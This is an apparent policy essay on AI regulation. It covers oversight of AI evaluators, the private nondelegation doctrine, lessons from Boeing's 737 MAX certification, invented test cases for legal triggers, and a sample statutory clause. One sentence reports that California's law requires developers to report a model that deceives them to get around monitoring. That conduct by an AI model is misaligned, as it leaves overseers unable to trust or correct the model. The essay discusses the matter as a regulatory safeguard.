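Anthropic's draft bill proposes a lighter version of this arrangement. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. But the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluator.

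The White House accord leaves even more undecided. The six companies are due to have outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but Reuters reports that minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know what to check. Because the commitments are voluntary, a bad audit would have no automatic legal consequence.

Other proposals, such as the SAFE AI Act draft, would have officials do the testing. Sara Jacobs, one of the draft's sponsors, says that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made developers submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal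 oversight into frontier AI*). Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which includes federal licences, would also leave the final decision to officials.

| | Who approves the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator checks | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | A government commission | Developers | Whether a developer meets the private body's standards | The developer loses its protection from some lawsuits |
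| Hadfield | A government licensing body | Mostly developers | Whether a developer meets requirements meant to achieve official outcomes | Penalties |
| Original FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department | Developers | Whether precautions are adequate | Recommendations, or referral for an emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators certify themselves | Developers may | Models and the company's practices | The department may ask a court to block the model |
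| SAFE AI Act draft | Evaluators are government staff | The government | Models, before in-house use and before release | The regulator can block the model |

Government testers don't have to please a client, which is a large advantage. But they are hard to recruit, and the government may have a dispute with a developer, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. An administration could punish a company more easily if government staff decided which models were dangerous. This risk is a fair argument for outside evaluators, or at least for strong rights of appeal.

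### How much power Congress can give a private body

Courts use the public function test to decide whether a private body must respect constitutional rights. A separate rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, limits Congress's ability to give such a body regulatory power.

In 1935 Congress let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree with miners' representatives on maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) because it let some companies impose rules on their competitors, which the Court called "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Congress then passed a law under which boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

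*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. Every quarter a private non-profit company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set what phone companies pay. The challengers thought the FCC approved the estimates without real scrutiny, since they take effect automatically if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, but the Court upheld the arrangement six to three. The FCC controls the company's board and budget, forbids it to make policy and can change its figures. Anyone who objects to a company decision can appeal to the FCC.

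A regulator may need more than the power to reject a private body's rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a horse racing law because the Federal Trade Commission could reject a private authority's safety rules but couldn't rewrite them. Congress quickly gave the agency the power to rewrite them.

The timing of government review also matters. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its rules. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure that would have put the expulsion into effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington found this probably unconstitutional, because the firm was likely to go out of business while it waited for review. The court let FINRA's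 case continue but blocked any expulsion until the SEC had a chance to review it.

So an agency should set the policy and be able to change the private body's rules and review the most severe penalties before they take effect. The original FRONTIER Act seems safe on this reading, because the verification organisation only reports and recommends. Anthropic's draft gives its evaluators even less power.

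Hadfield's scheme is more exposed because private regulators would write requirements that developers had to obey, while the government would set broad outcomes without approving each requirement. The SEC, by contrast, approves FINRA's rules. Congress could add an approval step, but the scheme would lose some of the speed it is meant to provide. Hadfield cites critics who think FINRA has become too much like a government agency.

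One advantage of Ball's scheme is that developers join by choice. But someone injured by a misused model would lose the right to sue the developer because of a private body's certificate, without having agreed to the scheme. A court might answer that the legislature removed that right and the private body only decided whether the developer met the conditions. That answer is weaker if the body also writes the conditions.

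### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The best evidence on what can go wrong comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but the law lets it appoint private people to do much of the work. The FAA used to choose individual engineers who worked for the manufacturers and dealt directly with FAA staff. From 2009, Boeing selected, managed and paid the members of its own certification unit, who made findings on the FAA's behalf. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 staff.

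The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

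The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that members of Boeing's unit knew about warning signs and didn't pass them on to the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. In 2013 a member of the unit agreed to a plan to avoid describing MCAS to outsiders as a new function, a description that might have meant more certification work and pilot training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

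Delegation was only one cause. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and they might have succeeded even if government engineers had done all the work. The FAA also communicated badly internally. According to the inspector general, the agency's flight test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers didn't.

Congress kept the system but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit and give members an FAA adviser. The law protects members' right to talk to the FAA directly and penalizes managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will react to certain new features before it delegates the findings.

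An expert panel that the act created reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still affect unit members' pay and furlough ranking, so part of the original conflict remained.

AI evaluators would usually work for a separate organisation, which is better than working for the developer. But with so few clients available, that organisation could face much the same pressure as Boeing's engineers. It would also have less to rely on when resisting, because it would often have to defend standards it had written itself, whereas Boeing's unit applied detailed federal standards for aircraft.

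### Duties for anyone whose finding has legal effect

The Constitution will rarely impose suitable duties on private evaluators, since private bodies have long inspected products and audited accounts. A statute would have to impose them, and the natural trigger is the function itself. Any organization that produces a finding on which a legal consequence depends should owe the same basic duties, whether it is a large accounting firm, a five-person laboratory or a government institute.

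Evaluators have to be financially independent of the developers they assess. Banning fees that depend on results is sensible, but a developer can still decline to hire a strict evaluator again. It would be better for the regulator to assign evaluators for fixed terms and pay them from a levy on developers. The levy should also cover computing costs. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the evaluation group METR used $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, on credits that OpenAI paid for. Ball suggests making evaluators' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them come from the industry. Government evaluators need similar protection from agencies that buy a developer's models or are fighting that developer in court.

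A licence is only weak evidence that an evaluator is competent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. A regulator could test evaluators by giving them models with deliberately hidden flaws and seeing who found them. That would also partly solve Hadfield's problem with rare disasters, because officials could compare evaluators without waiting for an attack. But the planted flaws might be easier to find than real ones, so a good score would not prove that an evaluator is competent.

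Other laws should copy the FRONTIER Act's rule that the government gets a report at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't soften it first. Individual evaluators should also be able to go directly to the regulator, as members of Boeing's unit now can, because their employer may want to keep the client happy.

The same bill is much weaker on liability. A licensed verification organisation would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. If an evaluator deliberately ignored a flaw and a cyberattack then cost hospitals $2 billion but injured nobody, the hospitals could not sue the evaluator.

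Some protection for evaluators makes sense, because few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bring a billion-dollar claim. Using government testers wouldn't necessarily help victims. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people couldn't sue the government over how the FAA had spot-checked aircraft designs. A reasonable compromise would make private evaluators liable for gross negligence up to a fixed multiple of their fees, and require them to carry insurance. Victims would still need to be able to claim the rest from the developer, which is a good reason not to combine this cap with the broad protection Ball offers developers.

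The Alpine case suggests that a developer should be able to appeal a bad finding before suffering serious harm. In an emergency, the regulator could suspend a model first and hold the hearing within days. The FRONTIER Act provides a hearing on emergency orders. Its verification section lets a developer respond to an ordinary assessment but provides no appeal, even though the developer must publish a redacted version of the assessment within 30 days.

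The developer will not appeal a finding that is too generous. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time, for instance to check the first one. Employees and outside researchers should be able to request such a review, and the regulator should have to give reasons if it refuses. Boeing had internal warnings about MCAS for years, and this right would have been most useful to the people who had seen the simulator results.

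## Four cases put through each test, and how the tests can be combined

The four cases below and all their figures are invented. In each, a mistake could hurt people who had no say in how the system was built or used.

### A small company that decides disability benefits

A company with 40 employees and $20 million in revenue downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to decide disability claims for a US state. The model's developer used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, and the fine-tuning adds 3 × 10^20, or 1/40,000 as much. The system decides 60,000 claims a year. Caseworkers look at a claim only if the applicant appeals.

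The company is far below every American threshold for compute or revenue, but it could get closer by choosing a larger free model. If the original developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train that model, the fine-tuned version would be a frontier model too, because AGORA's text of California's SB 53 counts the original training run. The company would probably still not be a frontier developer, since that depends on how much computing power the company itself used, but the wording is open to dispute.

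A function-based law like Colorado's fits better. It covers eligibility for public benefits and takes effect in January, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The company would count as a developer because it deliberately turned a general model into a benefits system. The law requires developers to disclose a system's known limits and any material updates, but not to test it. The deployer must explain a refusal, but it is unclear who that would be here, because the law defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a state agency.

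The facts fit the delegated function test because the state has handed over its own task, but a benefits applicant usually has no statute like the ones Mobley is using against Workday.

The public function test is a weak basis for treating a company as a state actor, even in this case. In the lawsuit over Michigan's MiDAS fraud-detection system, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) treats two contractors as state actors but says that the public function category "plays no role here". The judge relied on how closely the contractors and the agency worked together. Contractors' staff sat with state employees, used state email addresses and answered partly to a state manager. A company that did the same job from its own office would be harder to hold to the Constitution.

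Someone who shows that a private company is a state actor may still lose their claim. According to FindLaw, a federal appeals court found that two contractors involved in Washington State's payroll for home carers were state actors, but the carer who sued lost her due process claim.

The missing duty is to test the system on the state's own applicants before it decides real claims. If the system wrongly refused 2% of claims, 1,200 people a year would lose benefits they were entitled to. An honest mistake by the company would not violate the Constitution.

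### A developer that keeps its strongest model in-house

A developer with $10 billion in revenue spends $6 billion a year on AI research. It trained its strongest model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP and has never released it. The model designs and runs 5,000 experiments a month, and staff read the plans for 1,500 of them beforehand.

This developer meets both the compute and the company-size tests, so California's duties on in-house use apply. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. But it must publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party. The risk summaries it sends to the state are exempt from California's public records law. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds a similar weakness in the EU AI Act, which has exceptions for internal deployment.

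The other tests don't apply. Colorado's law covers decisions about individuals and leaves out developers who build a system only for internal purposes. Nobody delegated the research to the company, and governments have never been the only ones to do it.

No one outside the company has to examine how it uses the model. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, but the audit will only check whether the developer follows its own framework. A developer could pass even if its framework lets 3,500 experiments a month start without anyone reading them first.

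### A vendor whose AI agent balances a power grid

A vendor with 300 employees and $90 million in revenue licenses a model from a large developer and builds an agent that matches electricity supply to demand for 3 million customers. The agent adjusts power stations every five minutes without anyone approving the changes.

The vendor is too small for the size test and didn't train the model. The model's developer may have duties under the frontier laws, but a long blackout that killed few people could fall outside those laws' definition of catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU's approach is broader and includes disruption to infrastructure.

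Whether a function-based law covers the agent depends on the jurisdiction. The EU's rules would probably cover it from December 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act already lists energy supply as a high-impact use. Colorado's law doesn't list energy and explicitly excludes technology for "system reliability".

Balancing the grid used to be the grid operator's job, so the facts again fit the delegated function test, but discrimination statutes offer no remedy for a blackout. After *Jackson*, the facts almost certainly don't meet the public function test.

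Industry rules may already bind the grid operator. The vendor still needs its own duty to test the agent before connecting it and after every update, and to make sure people can take over if it fails.

### A firm that runs hundreds of cheap models together

A firm with 12 employees and $3 million in revenue has never trained or bought a model. It downloads five free ones, each with 30 billion parameters and trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and runs 400 copies of them together. Some copies read code, some try to break it, and others check the results. In six months, the copies find 90 serious flaws in software that hospitals and banks use.

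Each model is far below 10^26. Adding the five together gives only 1.5 × 10^25. Counting all 400 copies gives 1.2 × 10^27, but a hospital that used 400 copies to transcribe doctors' notes would reach the same total.

Counting inference, the computation that people use to run a model, would not catch this firm either. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so if every copy wrote 100 tokens a second:

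- Tokens in a month: 400 × 100 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10^11.
- Compute in a month: 2 × (30 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

At that rate the firm would need almost 1,400 years to reach 10^26 operations. Reading code would add to the total, but even with 100 times as much computation the firm would need about 14 years. Lowering the threshold for inference would cover thousands of ordinary businesses before it covered this firm.

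The remaining tests don't help, because Colorado's law excludes cybersecurity technology, no customer has given the firm a task, and private researchers have always looked for software flaws. The firm still has no duty to report the flaws it finds to somebody who can get them fixed, or to guard the list until then, even though anyone who stole it would have 90 ways to attack hospitals and banks.

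### The results together

| | Compute | Company size | Function-based | Delegated function | US public function | Missing duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits company | No | No | Yes in Colorado, but not in most states | Facts fit, but usually no statute to apply | Doubtful; joint action is likelier | Test the system on the state's own applicants |
| In-house developer | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Let outsiders examine in-house use |
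| Grid vendor | No | No | Yes in South Korea, later in the EU, not in Colorado | Facts fit, but no suitable statute | No | Test the agent before use and after updates; keep a manual fallback |
| Vulnerability firm | No | No | No | No | No | Report serious flaws and guard them |

### Joining triggers with "and" or "or"

A legislature that wants to cover all four cases has to combine triggers. Coverage then depends heavily on whether a system must meet every trigger or only one.

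Most American proposals apply only to developers that meet several conditions at once. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an advocacy group's blueprint, covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Under the original FRONTIER Act, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a "large" developer would need a model above 10^26 FLOP, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a mixed trigger could be a sensible step toward a purely company-based one. These rules exempt small companies, but they cover only the in-house developer among the four cases. Officials couldn't lower the FRONTIER Act's thresholds to reach the others, because the bill only lets them raise the figures.

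*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the alternative of several thresholds, any one of which would be enough to cover a developer. One would be for general capability and others for particular "risk verticals". A threshold for finding software flaws might cover the vulnerability firm, if people could agree on how to test for that ability.

South Korea has the broadest combination already in force. Eichen, writing for the privacy association IAPP, explains that the AI Basic Act has one set of duties for state-of-the-art models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and another for high-impact uses such as energy supply, health care and lending. The act would cover the grid vendor and probably the benefits company. The in-house developer might not be covered, because the act defines a developer as someone who develops *and provides* AI. Neither set of duties seems to apply to the vulnerability firm.

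The Korean act also shows that a law with a wide scope can achieve little. Another IAPP commentary calls the framework "largely an empty shell". The largest administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000 at the exchange rate in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The ministry is generally not imposing fines in 2026 except after serious harm, such as a death.

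### Three ways to combine the rules

A legislature could set basic duties for everyone who performs a listed task, then add duties for the largest developers. This follows the argument for using both kinds of rule in finance. The combination would cover the benefits company, the grid vendor and the in-house developer, and also the vulnerability firm if legislators listed its task. In the United States, Congress and the states could each enact part of it. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from writing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, but would leave them free to regulate how people use AI and what state agencies buy. Congress could therefore regulate the laboratory while a state regulated its own benefits software.

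The second option combines a company-size trigger with a power to designate critical systems. Officials could designate the grid agent without covering all energy software. They should designate the system instead of the vendor, since a vendor with one large customer might not look important to the whole industry. But someone has to start each designation, and American financial regulators have designated no company since 2014. A benefits system used in one state could go undesignated for a long time.

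A statute could also extend public-law duties to contractors, as the UK Parliament did for care homes. This is the best of the three for the benefits company, because applicants could demand notice, reasons and a hearing without proving whose email addresses the staff used. Such a statute would not cover the laboratory or the vulnerability firm, and would cover the grid vendor only if a public body ran the grid.

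The strongest combination seems to be basic duties set by task, extra duties for large developers, and a contractor rule for public benefits. Designation works better as a reserve power for systems the list misses.

### A sample clause

A short version might read:

> 1. This section applies to anyone who, in the course of business, supplies or operates a system that (a) materially influences decisions about who receives a public benefit; (b) controls equipment on which a public electricity or water supply depends; or (c) searches for unknown weaknesses in software that other people use.
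> 2. Under (a) or (b), that person must test the system on its task before first use and after each material change, and must report serious failures to the regulator within 72 hours.
> 3. Under (a), that person also owes applicants the notice, reasons and hearing that the public body owes them.
> 4. Under (c), that person must guard the system's findings and report serious weaknesses confidentially to the regulator within 72 hours.
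> 5. A developer that, with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research last year must report every three months on how much of that research its own systems carry out, and must admit the regulator's examiners.

"Materially influences" comes from Colorado's law, and the $1 billion figure comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan. The quarterly report follows ARI, which would also give developers four business days to disclose material changes. The clause doesn't require a system to count as AI. A definition limited to machine learning could have excluded MiDAS, which used logic trees according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

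The clause covers all four cases, but that is weak evidence for it because it was worded to fit them. Six more invented cases are a harder test.

It covers two that it should probably leave alone:

- A bank's security team checks the bank's own app. The team would have to report every serious weakness, even one it fixed the same afternoon.
- A company's software controls 300 home batteries that feed the public grid. A fault would hardly affect anyone else.

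It misses four that it should probably cover:

- A vendor's score helps judges decide who stays in jail before trial.
- An AI agent runs a dam that prevents floods but supplies neither water nor electricity.
- The publisher of the benefits company's free model knows about a dangerous flaw and tells nobody.
- A start-up spends $400 million a year on research that its models carry out almost entirely by themselves.

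Of the ten cases, the clause gets four right, covers two it shouldn't and misses four it should cover. The six extra cases were chosen to expose faults, so these results don't show how often the clause would be wrong in general.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Legislators could exempt weaknesses that a company promptly fixes in its own software, and apply (b) only to systems that could cut off at least 100,000 homes. They could add jails and flood defences to the list, and let the regulator propose further tasks. They could also require model publishers to disclose flaws they know about. The start-up is a harder case, because a $300 million threshold would cover it but would also cover companies whose researchers still do most of the work. A trigger based on the share of experiments that start before anyone has read them would track the danger more closely, but officials would have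 to enter the laboratory to find out whether it applied.

### Overlapping duties

In Colorado, the benefits company or the agency might have to send an explanation within 30 days after a decision. The sample clause would also require notice and a hearing, which may have to come before the state stops paying someone. Applicants could get two letters about one decision, with different deadlines and instructions.

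Several laws and proposals solve this by letting one piece of work satisfy two rules. Colorado accepts the notice that federal law requires from lenders if it covers what Colorado requires. California can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule. ARI would treat compliance with federal rules as satisfying any state rule that is no stricter. In South Korea, a company that uses a developer's system without materially changing it can adopt the developer's measures on risk, explanations and user protection, but must still arrange its own human oversight and keep its own documents.

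The sample clause needs something similar, because it requires both suppliers and operators to test. One good test of the benefits system should count for both the company and the state. Otherwise both might pay for the same work, or each might assume the other had done it.

### Unclear responsibility

The MiDAS lawsuit shows that shared work can make it hard to tell who is responsible. A state manager testified that some employees of FAST Enterprises had helped draft the language of the agency's forms. Two other witnesses said that no contractor's staff had decided what the notices and questionnaires said. FAST's contract made it responsible for the templates but not the content. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan still couldn't settle the question in 2022, five years after the lawsuit began.

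A combined law should therefore name one party for each duty and let injured people go to that party first. For the benefits system, the company could be responsible for testing and the agency for the hearing. The agency would also have to approve the wording of each letter and record who wrote it. If the company then changed the model without telling the agency, the law could move the agency's share of the liability to the company. This is less flexible than letting a court divide the blame afterward, but an applicant would know whom to sue.

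### Too much work for the regulator

ARI expects that the government could keep enough expertise but could not continuously examine every developer and every kind of risk. It calls the likely problem "one of volume, not competence". ARI is writing about a handful of developers, and duties that depend on the task would cover far more companies.

Suppose a regulator has 40 examiners who work in pairs, and each review takes a pair three weeks. In a 48-week year they can finish 320 reviews. If the clause covered 3,000 systems and each had two material changes a year, companies would produce 6,000 sets of test results. The examiners could check about 5% of them, leaving no time for the large developers.

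A well-chosen trigger can save some of this effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators still rely on the training figures that companies report and have no independent technical way to check them. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that officials would end up auditing training runs only to learn whether the law applied. SB 53 requires the department that reviews its definitions to aim for ones that outsiders can verify. Anyone can see that a company decides benefit claims, and auditors can check what it spends. The sample clause therefore contains no compute threshold, although compute could still help officials decide which large developers to inspect first.

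The regulator can also rely on other people to find some of the problems. Rejected applicants can complain, so officials could review a benefits system when appeals against its decisions start to succeed unusually often. Scheduled inspections matter most for the laboratory, because outsiders can't complain about an experiment they never hear of. The grid agent also needs a check in advance, since the first sign of a problem might be a blackout, but engineers at an energy regulator could probably do this better than a new AI office.
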